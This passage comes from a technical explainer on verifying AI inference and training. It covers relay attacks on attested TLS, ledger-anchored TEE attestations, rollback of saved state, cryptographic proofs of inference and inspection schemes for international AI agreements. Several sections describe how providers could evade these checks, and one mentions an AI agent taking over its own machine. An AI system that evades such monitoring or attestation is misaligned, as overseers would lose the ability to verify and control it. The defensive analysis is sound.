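| Attestation nonce and server's public key | Edgeless Systems' Contrast, Cocos AI, an industry prototype, Meta's updated design | None |
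| Attestation nonce, server's public key and early exporter | An early version of an IETF proposal | 1 |

None of the seven prevented relay attacks. In March, *Relay Attacks in Intra-handshake Attestation for Confidential Agentic AI Systems* (Sardar, 2026) had reported that all seven failed even level 1. According to the later results, the three that use the early exporter do reach level 1, but that level still does not protect the clinic's data.

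The main obstacle is that the level 3 key depends on every handshake message up to the server's "Finished", but the server has to send its report before then. The researchers' repair changes the server's signature step and reaches level 2. They concluded that level 3 may be impossible within the handshake without further assumptions.

Trail of Bits had reviewed Private Processing, which runs AI features in WhatsApp, but missed the relay attack. According to Sardar, one of the people involved in the review explained that they had not used formal methods. Meta has since changed the design, but in *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (September 2026), Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues still judged both Private Processing and Contrast vulnerable.

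### The key the attacker needs first

CVE-2026-33697 records this flaw in Cocos AI, a system for running AI workloads in TEEs. The entry, reproduced in CVEFeed's *CoCoS attested TLS is vulnerable to relay attacks*, covers versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2 on both AMD and Intel hardware. The attacker must first obtain the temporary private key that the server uses in the handshake. The attestation report is tied to that key but not to the connection, so the design fails if anyone outside the TEE has a copy of the key.

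Sources differ on how hard it is for an attacker to get the key. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-33697*, an entry in a vulnerability database, states that it takes physical access or an advanced attack that infers secrets from a processor's behaviour. Sardar and colleagues add two easier ways. A bug in the program could leak the key, or the operator could create it elsewhere and load it into the TEE, leaving a copy outside. Their September draft also mentions guessable keys. Some AMD Zen 5 processors could return poor random numbers while reporting success, although the draft does not claim that this has exposed any particular attested TLS system.

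A provider that owns the server has physical access to it and could try an attack like TEE.fail. A report that includes only the client's random number isn't tied to any server key, so relaying it doesn't require a stolen key.

Sardar argues that attestation adds little in these designs, because ordinary TLS already keeps impostors out if the server's key is safe, and attestation does not help if the key leaks. This is slightly unfair, because the clinic cannot learn from an ordinary certificate what code is using the key. But Sardar is right that attestation was supposed to protect customers from an operator who might have a copy of the key.

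The CVE has a severity score of 7.5 out of 10. The August draft of *Intra-handshake Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, 2026) compares this with scores of 5.9 or less for several attacks on TEE hardware, as evidence that attested TLS is among the weakest links in confidential computing. The comparison is misleading because TEE.fail and WireTap, which chip makers treat as out of scope, have no score. By September the list of published entries had grown to 14, but three describe the original Cocos AI flaw and seven concern the products of one company, Privasys.

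### The response at the IETF

The researchers notified the first vendor in October 2025 and the IETF, which maintains the TLS standard, in January 2026. Cocos AI's *TLS and TEEs* accepted the finding and set out plans to fix the flaw. In July, the Confidential Computing Consortium's attestation group declared its prototype vulnerable and archived it, and the IETF proposal behind that prototype was withdrawn by its authors. Privasys archived its early-attestation code in September and moved to attestation after the handshake.

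By then the level 3 key exists, so the server can produce a report tied to it. *Remote Attestation with Exported Authenticators* (Sardar, Fossati and colleagues, 2026) proposes doing this with an existing TLS feature that lets one side present further credentials over an open connection. The clinic's software would have to wait for the report before sending x. The server can also send a new report later without reconnecting, which matters when a connection stays open for days.

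Sardar's August draft says only that its contributors "believe" this approach can reach level 3, which is weaker support than their proofs against the seven bindings. Sardar, the strongest critic of early attestation, also co-wrote the proposal and so has a stake in it.

*Secure Evidence and Attestation Transport*, the charter of the responsible IETF group, SEAT, calls for a standard that ties attestation to a TLS 1.3 connection without changing existing messages or the way TLS derives its keys. In November 2025, an IETF area director told the group that nothing was excluded yet and that it should discuss use cases first.

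A rival proposal keeps attestation inside the handshake. *Early Attestation at SEAT, IETF-125*, by Sheffer, Fossati and colleagues, reported that they had separated the value in the report from TLS's key derivation to comply with the charter. Sardar objected at the March 2026 meeting that the proposal still broke the charter. The August draft adds the security objection that a relay remains possible because the new value is not derived directly from any secret the client and server share. The rival proposal now also includes attestation after the handshake. Sardar replies that this later step may stop relays, but that the earlier one then only adds complexity.

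The two sides of the dispute overlap, since Sheffer and Fossati also co-wrote the post-handshake proposal. The group had not settled the matter by July 2026, when *Secure Evidence and Attestation Transport (SEAT) Architecture* (Ritz, Fossati and colleagues, 2026) described both timings and ways to combine them. SEAT's charter page lists no draft for the planned standard. A vendor that advertises attested TLS is therefore not yet following an agreed standard, and the clinic has to ask when the server produces its report and what ties that report to the connection.

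### Whether the hardware is at fault

Van Lare (2026) argues in *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real* that the researchers broke one way of binding a report to a connection, and that the hardware and the reports still work as designed. Van Lare was objecting to press coverage that described the finding as a break in confidential computing itself. Van Lare is vice president of engineering at Anjuna, which sells confidential computing software, but the objection is correct, since the researchers' proofs assume sound hardware.

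His alternative is to attest each TEE first, give a secret only to those that pass, and build the encrypted connection from that secret. An impostor that never passed lacks the secret, so it can't establish the connection. This is the same idea as releasing a model's decryption key after attestation.

The research supports this approach less than Van Lare claims. Sardar and colleagues recommend attesting after the handshake, and they found replay and diversion attacks on designs that attest before it. A secret released to a TEE can also leak from it, just as the temporary key can in Cocos AI. How well Anjuna's version works depends on how it delivers the secret and how long the secret stays in use.

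### TLSLatch

Gu and colleagues published a different repair in September 2026. Their system, TLSLatch, attests the server's key share gˢ, which is new for every connection. It adds a small program at each end and leaves the application, the TLS library and the certificates unchanged.

On the server, a program inside the TEE watches the handshake messages that leave the machine. It matches each key share to the active local connection that sent it, and requests a report whose report data contains:

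H(server role, group, gˢ)

Here "group" identifies the mathematical setting in which the two sides compute their key shares. The program never accepts a key share submitted by someone else, because outsiders could then use the program to vouch for them.

On the clinic's computer, another program lets the first handshake message out and then holds back everything else the computer tries to send on that connection. The server's reply still comes in, so the TLS library can check the certificate while the TEE produces its report. The program computes the hash from the key share the clinic actually received and compares it with the hash in the report. If the report is valid and the hashes match, the program releases the waiting messages and stops holding back traffic. Otherwise it discards them, so x never leaves the clinic.

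Suppose an attacker has stolen the provider's certificate key. If the attacker uses its own key share, no genuine report contains the matching hash. If the attacker passes on the TEE's share, the report matches, but it does not know s and so cannot derive the keys to read x.

The written proof assumes that the server's operating system and TLS library are approved and keep s inside the TEE, and that nobody can forge reports. It also assumes a full handshake, without the TLS shortcuts for resuming an earlier session or sending data immediately. TLSLatch needs the TLS connection to run all the way to the TEE, so it would not suit a service whose ordinary gateway decrypts requests on the way.

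Gu and colleagues tested TLSLatch with a server on Hygon CSV, a Chinese technology for protecting virtual machines, and clients on Linux, Windows and macOS. For a one-kilobyte request on a new connection, TLSLatch added 2.9 to 5.8 milliseconds. The request took about as long as with TLS+RA, a design that requires changes to the TLS library. Sending 64 megabytes took 0.4 to 4.6% longer than with plain TLS, because TLSLatch does nothing once the connection is approved.

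The slowdown is much greater for a busy server that receives many new connections. Each report took about 3.4 milliseconds to generate, which limits the machine to roughly 300 a second. With 64 simultaneous requests, TLSLatch handled 271 per second, about 9% of the rate for plain TLS. A clinic that keeps one connection open all day incurs the delay once, but a consumer app with millions of short connections would need many more machines or a faster way to produce reports.

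A batch mode restores 94% of the plain TLS rate by covering many connections with one report. In the tests, confirmation came about 4.5 seconds after the oldest connection in a batch. The clinic could still reject an answer from the wrong machine before acting on it, but it would already have sent that machine the patient's history.

### The same code on many machines

Tying a report to the right connection does not show whose machine is at the other end. A measurement identifies code, and anyone with a copy of that code can run it on a genuine chip. If the clinic accepts every machine with M's published measurement, an attacker can set up such a machine, divert the connection to it and present a valid report for that connection.

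The approved program may still protect x from the attacker's ordinary software, but the attacker has physical possession of the machine and can try the physical attacks of 2025. Gu and colleagues state that their proof does not cover an accepted machine that discloses its secrets to the attacker. Ownership endorsements limit the clinic to machines held by a named organisation, but they do not distinguish between that organisation's machines.

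Two uncompromised machines with the same measurement can also differ in ways that matter to the clinic. One might hold another customer's records, or run in a country where the clinic isn't allowed to send patient data. If the clinic needs a particular machine, it has to check that machine's identity as well as the measurement, and tie both to the key that encrypts x.

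## Recording attestations on a ledger

When answer y arrives, a valid attestation report gives the clinic good evidence that M produced it. Anchoring the report preserves that evidence for a dispute six months later. The main weakness of anchoring is that a ledger preserves false entries just as well as true ones, and attestation helps with this.

### A recorder inside the TEE

Suppose the measured program that runs M also writes the log entry, putting the hashes of the weights, x and y in a signed report, and the provider anchors the hash of that report. As long as the TEE is not compromised, the provider's staff could not have falsified those hashes, so the record has the capture authenticity that anchoring alone cannot provide.

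The hardware's signature already protects the report from editing, so anchoring mainly prevents the provider from replacing it with a report from a later run that gave a milder answer. If the first report's hash reached the ledger within a minute of the answer, the provider can't pass off the later report as the original, because the later report's hash doesn't match the ledger entry.

### EQTY Lab's Verifiable Compute

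EQTY Lab (2024) announced a product of this kind, Verifiable Compute, together with Intel and NVIDIA. It runs in virtual machines protected by Intel TDX and extends the protection to NVIDIA's H100 and H200 GPUs. EQTY Lab (2025) deployed it on NVIDIA's newer Blackwell GPUs, using machines from the British company SCAN. According to Intel, customers can also have its Trust Authority service check the environment. The chip makers thus supply the isolation and the attestation keys, while EQTY Lab supplies a "notary" that records the data and code each step uses.

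The TEEs produce attestations for steps such as training, testing and running a model, and EQTY Lab's tools compile these attestations into a manifest. Hedera says the manifest is anchored on its ledger, which supplies the timestamp.

Morrison, who had joined EQTY Lab, demonstrated the product on MindEye 2, a medical imaging project. A viewing tool displayed the training data, the tests the model had passed and the chips used. The manifest leaves out the model and the data, so an outside auditor could verify the test results without seeing either or repeating the computation. Morrison put the computing overhead at 10%.

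If matching hashes link the attestations, a verifier could detect a test of a different model, but not the omission of ten further tests with worse results. Hedera doesn't specify whether the program that compiles the manifest runs inside a TEE. If it runs outside, the operator can choose which attestations to include.

The companies promise much more than dated attestations. For example, Hedera's *Bringing trust to AI on next generation hardware from NVIDIA and Intel* (2025) promises "cryptographic proof of every computation". The table pairs each main claim with the part of the product that could support it.

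| Claim | Part that could support it | What that part can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of every computation | Intel and NVIDIA hardware | Which code the TEE loaded and which hashes it recorded, if nobody has extracted the keys |
| An immutable audit trail | Hedera's ledger | That nobody has changed an anchored manifest, but not that it includes every run |
| Explainable AI | None | Which model and data a step used, but not why the model gave its answer |
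| Compliance with the EU AI Act | EQTY Lab's policy checks, run on attested hardware | That a program made certain checks, but not that they satisfy the Act |
| A 400,000-fold speed increase | TEEs, used in place of slower cryptography | That hardware signatures are much cheaper to produce than some cryptographic proofs |

Besides keeping a record, the policy checks can halt an AI system when a required control is missing, a feature EQTY Lab describes as a "governance gate." This could stop a bad answer before it reaches the clinic, but only if someone has chosen the right controls.

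The speed figure compares the product with "conventional cryptographic methods", but neither company says which methods those are. Morrison's 10% figure would be more useful to a customer deciding whether to add protection to an ordinary server.

Morrison also said the demonstration had verified that the chips were in North Carolina. The attestation reports alone could not show this, so someone has to vouch for their location.

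It is hard to tell how widely customers use the product. EQTY Lab announced deliveries to its first clients in December 2024. Hedera gave the launch date as early 2025 in one text and 2026 in another.

A newer product, Verifiable Runtime, moves the recorder to a separate chip. EQTY Lab (2026) runs it on NVIDIA's BlueField processor. The processor has direct access to the memory where an AI agent runs, and it signs hashes of the agent's code and state. An agent that takes over its own machine cannot reach the recorder through software. This helps more against a misbehaving agent than against a dishonest provider, which has physical possession of both processors. EQTY Lab does not mention a ledger in its announcement, so a customer who wants dated records may have to arrange the anchoring separately.

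### A public log of approved code

A provider could show an auditor one program and serve the clinic another, and each would produce a valid report with its own measurement. To prevent this, the provider can publish the measurement of every approved program in a transparency log, and customers' software can refuse any machine whose measurement is not listed. The provider would then have to list any special version for the clinic where everyone can see it.

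Apple built such a log for the service that handles AI requests too demanding for an iPhone or Mac. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes what happens when a user's device makes a request:

1. The device asks for available servers. A load balancer offers a small selection without knowing who the user is.
2. The device checks each server's certificate and compares its attested measurements with the releases in the log.
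3. It encrypts the request so that only servers that pass can read it.

The anonymity in the first step supports the log because someone who has broken into one server cannot steer a chosen user's requests to it. An attack on that user would have to be broad enough that others would probably notice.

Apple publishes the software behind each log entry within 90 days, or sooner if it releases a relevant update. Until then, researchers may have only a hash. Apple could therefore run a harmful version for weeks before outsiders could examine it, but it could not later remove the entry without detection. The log deters such behaviour more than it prevents it, and only if someone examines the releases. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* describes tools that let researchers check the log's consistency, download each release and run it on a Mac.

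*OpenPcc* (2026), a paper on an open alternative, makes two objections to Apple's design. Apple publishes only part of the source code, so outsiders can inspect the finished programs but not rebuild them. Apple also designs the hardware, certifies it and runs the service, so users who don't trust the operator have no other party to rely on.

Apple partly addressed the second objection in June 2026, when it extended the service to Google's data centres. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes machines with Intel TDX, NVIDIA GPUs and Google's Titan security chip. The attestation relies on at least two independent vendors wherever a compromised component could leak user data. According to Google Cloud, Apple and Google developed open-source software for the host machines. Apple still decides which software its devices accept. It planned to phase in the full protections over the summer.

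Apple also keeps an append-only ledger of all the Google Cloud hardware in the service, to guard against tampering in the supply chain. If devices check such a ledger before sending any data, it could also stop a forger who has stolen a key from a processor not listed in it.

Checking an attestation against a log of approved code cannot reveal anything that the attestation leaves out. Clubic's *Il reçoit 150 000 dollars pour avoir réussi à hacker Apple* reports that a researcher found a flaw, since fixed, that let him add files to one of Apple's servers in a test environment without changing the attestation result.

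Customers can use the same method to check a verifier. Microsoft's Azure Attestation service checks reports on customers' behalf, and Microsoft includes the service in its log of signed code. A customer can compare the measurement of the running service with the logged release.

For the clinic, the log is most useful if the measurement also covers M's weights. If the log lists only a general-purpose loader, the provider can still load a cheaper model for some customers.

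### OpenPcc and its measured overhead

*OpenPcc* aims to provide protection like Apple's on hardware anyone can buy. The server commits an encryption key in its TDX report, and Intel's attestation service signs a token covering both the CPU and the GPU. A gateway stores the token and passes it to customers. The customer's software checks the token's signature, its contents and the committed key, then encrypts the question so the gateway can't read it.

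The researchers ran Llama-3 8B on one H100 and compared it with the same service without hardware protection. They tested 16 combinations of prompt length and batch size. The median increase in the wait for the first token was 6.73%, and the median loss of throughput was 3.78%. In the worst case, a single short prompt, the wait grew by 28.9% because the GPU had so little work to do that the fixed overhead made up a larger share of the time.

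Attestation took about two seconds, but many requests can share one token. If N requests share it, the average attestation cost per request is

2,032 ÷ N + 1.53 milliseconds

where the second term is the time the customer's software needs for its checks. For 100 requests this comes to 21.9 milliseconds. Intel's tokens last five minutes, enough for about 200 answers of 128 tokens produced one after another, which brings the cost to about 12 milliseconds.

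These figures do not include a log of approved code, because the prototype doesn't have one. It starts from a standard Debian Linux image that outsiders cannot rebuild and get the same measurement. The paper gives its own design the top rating for reproducible builds in a comparison with other systems, but lists both the reproducible image and the log as future work.

The prototype's checks are also looser than the clinic would want. They accept machines that Intel rates as out of date, and the only CPU measurement they explicitly list covers the firmware. If the customer's software verifies nothing further, a provider could change the serving software and still pass the checks.

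An independent operator would run the planned log, and customers would refuse any measurement missing from it, even if the hardware report was valid. The log would have to handle several providers and several current versions at once. The plan leaves open how to withdraw a faulty version. Entries in an append-only log cannot be deleted, so a later entry would have to mark the version as no longer acceptable to customers.

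### A report dated before its key was stolen

Suppose the provider anchored the report for y in March 2025, and someone stole that chip's attestation key in October 2025, the month the TEE.fail attack was published. In November, an auditor examines the report.

Without the anchor, the auditor cannot rule out that the provider forged the report in late October and filled in details to suit a March answer. The same doubt applies to every report from that chip, including the genuine ones. The anchor shows the auditor that the report existed by March, so someone who obtained the key in October could not have signed it.

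A report forged with a stolen key cannot exist before the theft. If the provider anchored a report before someone stole the key, the theft is therefore no reason to doubt that report.

This works only if the anchored hash covers the signature. If the provider anchored only the unsigned contents, it could write false contents in March and sign them with the stolen key in October. The clinic should also save the chip's certificates and evidence from March that they had not been revoked. Once the chip maker revokes the certificate, an ordinary verifier will reject every report from that chip, so the auditor needs a rule for accepting reports made before the theft.

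Promptly anchoring answers signed with a key made inside the TEE protects them in the same way. If a bug exposes that key in October, a thief can sign new answers but can't add them to a batch anchored in March.

The weak point is that the date of the theft may be unknown. Investigators usually know when someone published an attack or found a device attached to a server, but an earlier theft may have gone unnoticed. If the provider secretly extracted the key in February 2025, it could forge a report in March and anchor it the same day, and the auditor could not tell it from an honest provider's report. Anchoring therefore narrows the question from whether anyone has ever stolen the key to whether anyone had stolen it by March. This helps against a provider that starts cheating only when the clinic complains.

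Hedera makes a broader claim for its timestamps, stating that verifiers can trust anchored attestations produced before anyone discovered a vulnerability "or after known patches have been implemented". Both parts of this claim are too strong. A flaw exists before researchers publish it, and the memory encryption that TEE.fail exploits was already in use in March 2025. A provider could also make a report in January, before a patch, and anchor it in June, after it. To rule that out, the verifier needs a recent nonce or a trustworthy firmware version in the report.

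The date also should not depend on the same hardware as the report. Microsoft's log runs on AMD chips, so a serious attack on those chips could cast doubt on both an AMD report and its date. When y arrives, the clinic can itself send the report's hash to a timestamp authority, which avoids both this problem and reliance on the provider.

### Restarting from an old saved state

A TEE protects a program while it is running. If the program has to keep data after a restart, such as a count of the questions it has answered, it must usually save a file on a disk that the provider controls. The program can encrypt and authenticate the file so that the provider can't read or alter it. But the provider can keep an old copy and return it after the restart, which is called a rollback. Because the old copy is genuine, the program can't detect from the file alone that a newer one exists.

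The provider that runs M 60 times and publishes only a flattering result can defeat a simple run counter with a rollback. If the program keeps its count in the saved file, the provider can restore the original file before each attempt. Every run is then counted as run 1 and gets a genuine report with that number.

Apple's servers avoid the problem by discarding their disk encryption keys at every reboot, so no old state survives. This suits a service that should forget its users, but it also means the server can't keep a count on its own disk. Services that retain information need another solution. Pogorelec (2026), in *Google plans to give Private AI Compute a memory that follows users*, reports that Google plans to add a memory that follows users from device to device. A successful rollback in such a service might bring back information that a user had deleted.

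To detect a rollback, the program needs a count stored somewhere the provider can't reset. With an outside ledger, run number n could go as follows:

1. The measured program sends the ledger a signed entry with its own identity, the number n and the hash of x.
2. It waits for a receipt for that entry and then runs M.
3. It sends a second entry with n and the hash of y.
4. It waits for the second receipt before it releases y.

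If the provider restores the state from before run 41, the program will try to register another run 41. The ledger rejects the entry if it enforces unique run numbers; otherwise it accepts the entry, and an auditor can later find the duplicate.

The order of the steps matters because, if the program released y first, the provider could read the answer, cut the network connection and restore the old state before anything reached the ledger. Registering x before the run also leaves a record of runs that the provider stops halfway.

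A simpler alternative is an outside counter service, which stores one number for each program and only increases it. This prevents the provider from reusing a number, but auditors get no public list of runs and have to trust whoever operates the counter.

Waiting for receipts adds delay. Microsoft's service may accept an entry first and supply the receipt later, and a blockchain that takes an hour to confirm entries would be too slow for conversation. Waiting is more practical for a safety test with 60 runs than for a service that answers thousands of questions a second. Anchoring runs in batches is faster, but the provider can then roll back any runs that have not yet reached the ledger.

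Readers can also use the numbers to spot missing runs. If the provider publishes only the report for run 37 and the ledger goes up to 60, a reader should ask for the other 59 results before believing the published one. If each run has a 5% chance of a flattering result, about three of the 60 would be flattering.

All of this depends on the measured code, which must number every run, including failures, and must not be able to run M without registering the run. The provider could also start a second copy of the program with a new identity and a count that begins again at 1, so the auditor needs either a record of every copy the provider started or a rule that only one particular copy may produce the results.

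A ledger's operator can also attempt a rollback by restarting the ledger from an older copy. If Microsoft's log had 5,000 entries and a dishonest operator restarted it from a copy with only the first 4,800, a customer with a receipt for entry 4,950 could prove that entries were missing. If nobody had kept receipts for the last 200 entries, the loss might go unnoticed. Microsoft recommends keeping receipts and checking the ledger's administrative entries for changes in the service's identity. An unexplained new identity should raise suspicion.

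### Runs and inputs outside the TEE

Even if every run in the scheme is numbered and anchored, the provider can still use machines outside it. It could run M a thousand times on an ordinary server, find a system prompt that makes M do well on a test, and then do one attested run. The ledger would correctly show only that run. Testers can make the trial runs less useful by keeping their questions secret until the attested run, as AVERI did with its test of Gemini.

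The hardware also cannot check whether information from outside the TEE is true. In Morrison's imaging example, the manifest can identify the data behind a test result, but it cannot show that the scans were labelled correctly. Morrison also said that the product can verify who ran a computation, but such a check usually shows only whose login or key was used, and a colleague may have borrowed it.

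A scanner that signs its own images would extend the evidence back to the scan, but someone could still enter the wrong patient's name. If clinic staff mistype a patient's weight in question x, M may recommend a dangerous dose, and the attestation report and the ledger will both correctly show that M received this question.

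## Checking AI computations without trusting the chip

Suppose two rival states agree that neither will train an AI model above a certain size, and each wants to check the other's data centres. Attestation depends on a chip maker, which may be based in one of the two states, so the other has to allow for a hidden backdoor or a leaked root key. The state under inspection also holds the machines, so it could extract attestation keys with physical attacks like those of 2025.

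### Attestation in plans for international agreements

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) separates declared from undeclared work. For declared work, inspectors need to confirm that models and outputs were produced as the state claims and that the models have the required properties. For undeclared work, they need to account for all use of known data centres and look for hidden ones.

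The report proposes six layers of verification: security features in the chips, network taps, sensors that record quantities such as power use, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. A full version of any one layer could in principle verify compliance by itself.

Baker and colleagues think that chip features could eventually leave the smallest margin of error, because they reveal the most about what a chip is doing. But existing chips may be too insecure and need replacing. They call for openly published security designs and for ways to check a scanned chip against its design. They expect states to be able to get around both the chip features and the external devices until much more research is done. Whistleblower programmes need no new technology, but it is unclear how well they would work if staff are loyal.

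Scanning a chip may not be enough to rule out malicious circuits. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey which concluded that no single technique for checking a chip's design and manufacture is enough against a highly capable adversary. Nobody can patch a malicious circuit after the chip has left the factory.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe a narrower use of attestation, in which two states could use TEEs to test each other's secret models and confirm that the tested model is the deployed one. They doubt that current chips are secure enough against a well-resourced state. Where the technology is not ready, they would rely on inspectors with physical access, who would count chips and install cameras.

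One proposal for checking a limit on training is "compute accounting". The data centre keeps a register of what its chips did, and inspectors verify part of it by repeating some of the work. The state under inspection then argues that too few unexplained chip-hours remain for a violation. For example, 10,000 chips provide 7.2 million chip-hours in 30 days. If inspectors can account for 7.1 million, the remaining 100,000 would be enough to run the whole cluster for ten hours.

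### Proving an answer with mathematics

Mathematical proofs of the kind that Gennaro and colleagues defined do not depend on any chip, and they now work for large language models. The provider first publishes a commitment to the weights W, such as a Merkle root. For each answer it then proves that

y = F(W, x, r)

where r is a random seed that the provider did not choose. The clinic doesn't need the weights to check the proof, and a zero-knowledge proof also keeps them secret.

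Many of these systems use a method called sumcheck, which lets a verifier check a very large sum without adding it up. The prover claims that S is the sum of a polynomial g(x₁, …, xₙ) over all 2ⁿ ways of setting its variables to 0 or 1.

1. The prover sends a polynomial g₁(X), which is the same sum with x₁ left open as X.
2. The verifier checks that g₁(0) + g₁(1) = S and picks a random number r₁. The prover now has to show that the sum with x₁ = r₁ equals g₁(r₁).
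3. They repeat this for the other variables. At the end the verifier needs only the single value g(r₁, …, rₙ), which it checks against commitments to the weights and the intermediate results.

If S is false, the prover has to send a wrong polynomial in some round. Two different polynomials of low degree agree at very few points, so a check at a random point almost always exposes the difference. A sum of 2³⁰ (about a billion) terms takes 30 rounds. In practice, the prover derives the random numbers by hashing its earlier messages, so it can write the whole proof alone and anyone can check it years later.

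The arithmetic uses whole numbers that wrap around at a prime p, as hours do on a clock. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) uses a prime just below 2³¹, which makes the prover fast but could let a wrong result pass because it is correct after wrapping, as 3 + 5 = 1 is when p = 7. Sable therefore also proves that no number in the computation grows large enough to wrap.

### How long the proofs take

Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* introduced FlashProve in November 2026, the same month Solberg published Sable. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) measured an older system, zkLLM.

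| System | Model | Proving time on one GPU | Compared with ordinary inference | Hides the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 7 billion parameters | 48 s for 2,048 tokens | 249 times | Yes |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | 92.5 s for 4,096 tokens | 41–50 times across its tests | No |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters, about 17 billion used per token | about 9 s per 1,024 tokens, in batches of 24 | 72–94 times | Yes |

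The comparisons are rough because each uses a different baseline. Sable's baseline is its own engine running a whole-number version of the model, while FlashProve's is a widely used serving program on eight GPUs. Even results for the same system vary. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports 388 seconds for zkLLM on a 7-billion-parameter model.

Progress has still been fast. According to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026), an earlier system called VerInf took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens with the model that FlashProve used. Solberg puts the cost of proving a 4,096-token request at 6.4 cents. A clinic could easily pay that to prove a disputed answer, but a provider could not afford a 40-fold increase in computing for every customer.

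Checking a proof takes little computation by comparison. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that a FlashProve proof of about 19 megabytes takes 21 seconds to check on a single processor thread. Committing to the weights takes 39 minutes and covers about 16 million requests. Sable's proof for 4,096 tokens is about seven times larger than FlashProve's and takes 19 seconds to check.

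The two systems also prove different things. By default, a FlashProve proof covers one token, the model's top choice after a given text of up to 1,024 tokens. An optional setting checks every token of a saved reply by a looser standard. Sable covers every token of the reply, the random choices among words, and the point at which the reply stops. But Sable's proofs reveal some information about the computation. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would leak a secret model's weights, so Sable suits public models.

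Both systems prove a whole-number version of the model, while providers normally serve one that uses floating-point numbers, which a computer rounds after each step. Ticong, in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*, reports that none of 192 ordinary replies matched FlashProve's version at every token. This is unsurprising. Solberg cites tests in which FlashProve's version and the 16-bit model chose different tokens at 6.8% of positions or more. At that rate, if the differences were independent, a 100-token reply would match throughout with probability

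0.932¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.0009

To prove its answers exactly, a provider therefore has to serve the whole-number version. The loss of quality seems tolerable, since Sable's versions of two Qwen3 models scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on tests of general knowledge and mathematics.

Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, avoids the conversion by proving only random samples of the ordinary floating-point computation. If a fraction σ of the work is bad, k samples catch it with probability

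1 − (1 − σ)ᵏ

With the default settings, a provider could skip almost half the work on every answer and still pass. Lowering the threshold from 50% to 10% raises the number of samples from 315 to 2,073. Proving an answer from a model with only 0.6 billion parameters took 450 seconds, and Song has not yet proved that this version keeps the weights secret.

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* goes further in the same direction. The provider commits to all the intermediate values of a computation, which took 5.8 milliseconds, and then reveals a few that the customer selects. This is tens of thousands of times faster than zkLLM in the same comparison, but the customer sees some of the weights and checks only a tiny part of the computation.

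### Running the work again

An auditor who has M's weights can run x through M and compare the result with y. This takes about as much computation as producing the original answer, and the auditor can do it for a small sample. If 0.1% of a data centre's records are false, 3,200 random checks have a 96% chance of finding at least one false record, however many records there are. If only one record in a million is false, the chance falls to 0.3%.

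But an honest re-run can give a different answer, even when the auditor uses the same random seed. GPUs round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions matters. In BF16, a 16-bit format common in AI, 256 + 1 rounds back to 256. Therefore

(256 + 1) + 1 = 256, but 256 + (1 + 1) = 258

GPUs usually add in a more precise format, where the order of addition still changes the result, but by less. That order depends on the chip, the software and how many other customers' questions the GPU is processing. When two words are almost equally likely, even a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and so change the text that follows.

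One solution is to accept small differences. In TOPLOC, as Solberg describes it, the provider saves a hash of selected features of the model's activations, its intermediate values. A verifier with the same model recomputes these features and checks whether they are close enough. Activation-DiFR, a newer method listed by the research programme MATS, reduces activations to small fingerprints. From two output tokens, it distinguished a model compressed to 4 bits from the original with an AUC above 0.999, meaning that a randomly chosen cheating case looked more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one more than 99.9% of the time. It also sends 25–75% less data than earlier methods.

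Without the provider's help, a customer can judge only the text, as Zhang and colleagues did with the shadow APIs. Song argues that this misses swaps that affect few requests. If a provider sends 2% of requests to a cheaper model, only about two of 100 test questions will reach it, which is too few for a statistical comparison. Activation fingerprints and re-runs work much better, but the verifier needs the weights, the full prompt and the random seed. If M is public, the clinic's auditor can get the weights and needs only a record of the full prompt and seed. If M is secret, the re-run has to be done by someone M's owner trusts.

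Verde uses refereed delegation, in which several machines do the same job and a referee settles any disagreement. The referee compares two runs at their midpoint, then at the midpoint of the half where they diverge, and continues until it finds the first step that differs. This takes about 20 comparisons for a job with a million steps, and the referee repeats only the step it finds. Song notes that at least one of the machines must be honest. Honest machines must also agree bit for bit, because otherwise the referee would have to investigate rounding differences.

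Getting identical results is becoming practical. Cankaya and colleagues report that many serving programs already repeat their results exactly when the hardware, software and batch size are the same. In 2026 the Chinese developer DeepSeek released GPU code that makes a large production model's results the same regardless of the batch, reportedly with little loss of speed. The provider still has to record the software version, the seed and how it divided the work among chips. An auditor who can't get the same hardware may be able to imitate the chip's rounding in software, but so far researchers have done this only for individual parts of a GPU.

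### Fixing the record before the check

Re-running part of a computation is a useful check only if there is a fixed record to compare it with. If inspectors ask a state for step 40,000 of a training run and the state has not committed to any record, it can invent starting weights, compute one step from them correctly and hand over the result. The re-run will match. To prevent this, the state has to anchor hashes of its weights, data and intermediate results before the inspectors choose a step at random.

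Mathematical proofs need the same precaution. The provider must commit to a set of weights before it answers, and the commitment must match a value that M's owner has published. If the provider commits only after the clinic complains, it can commit to the cheaper model and truthfully prove that this model produced y.

A state can anchor hashes of records for a training run that never took place, while its chips were doing something else. Inspectors need evidence from outside the state's control that the chips were running the recorded work.

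### Tapping the cables

Cankaya and colleagues propose checking AI computations with a device on every cable between a data centre and the outside world. The device hashes all traffic and sends only the hashes to inspectors, while the state being inspected keeps the traffic. Later, the inspectors pick some hashes, and the state has to supply the matching data to a secure facility, which re-runs the work without showing the data to the inspectors.

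Neither side has to trust a processor that the other supplied. A passive optical splitter, a piece of glass that divides a light signal, gives the state a copy of everything sent to the inspectors, so the state can confirm that they receive only hashes. Another splitter lets the inspectors check that the state has not tampered with the hashes on the way.

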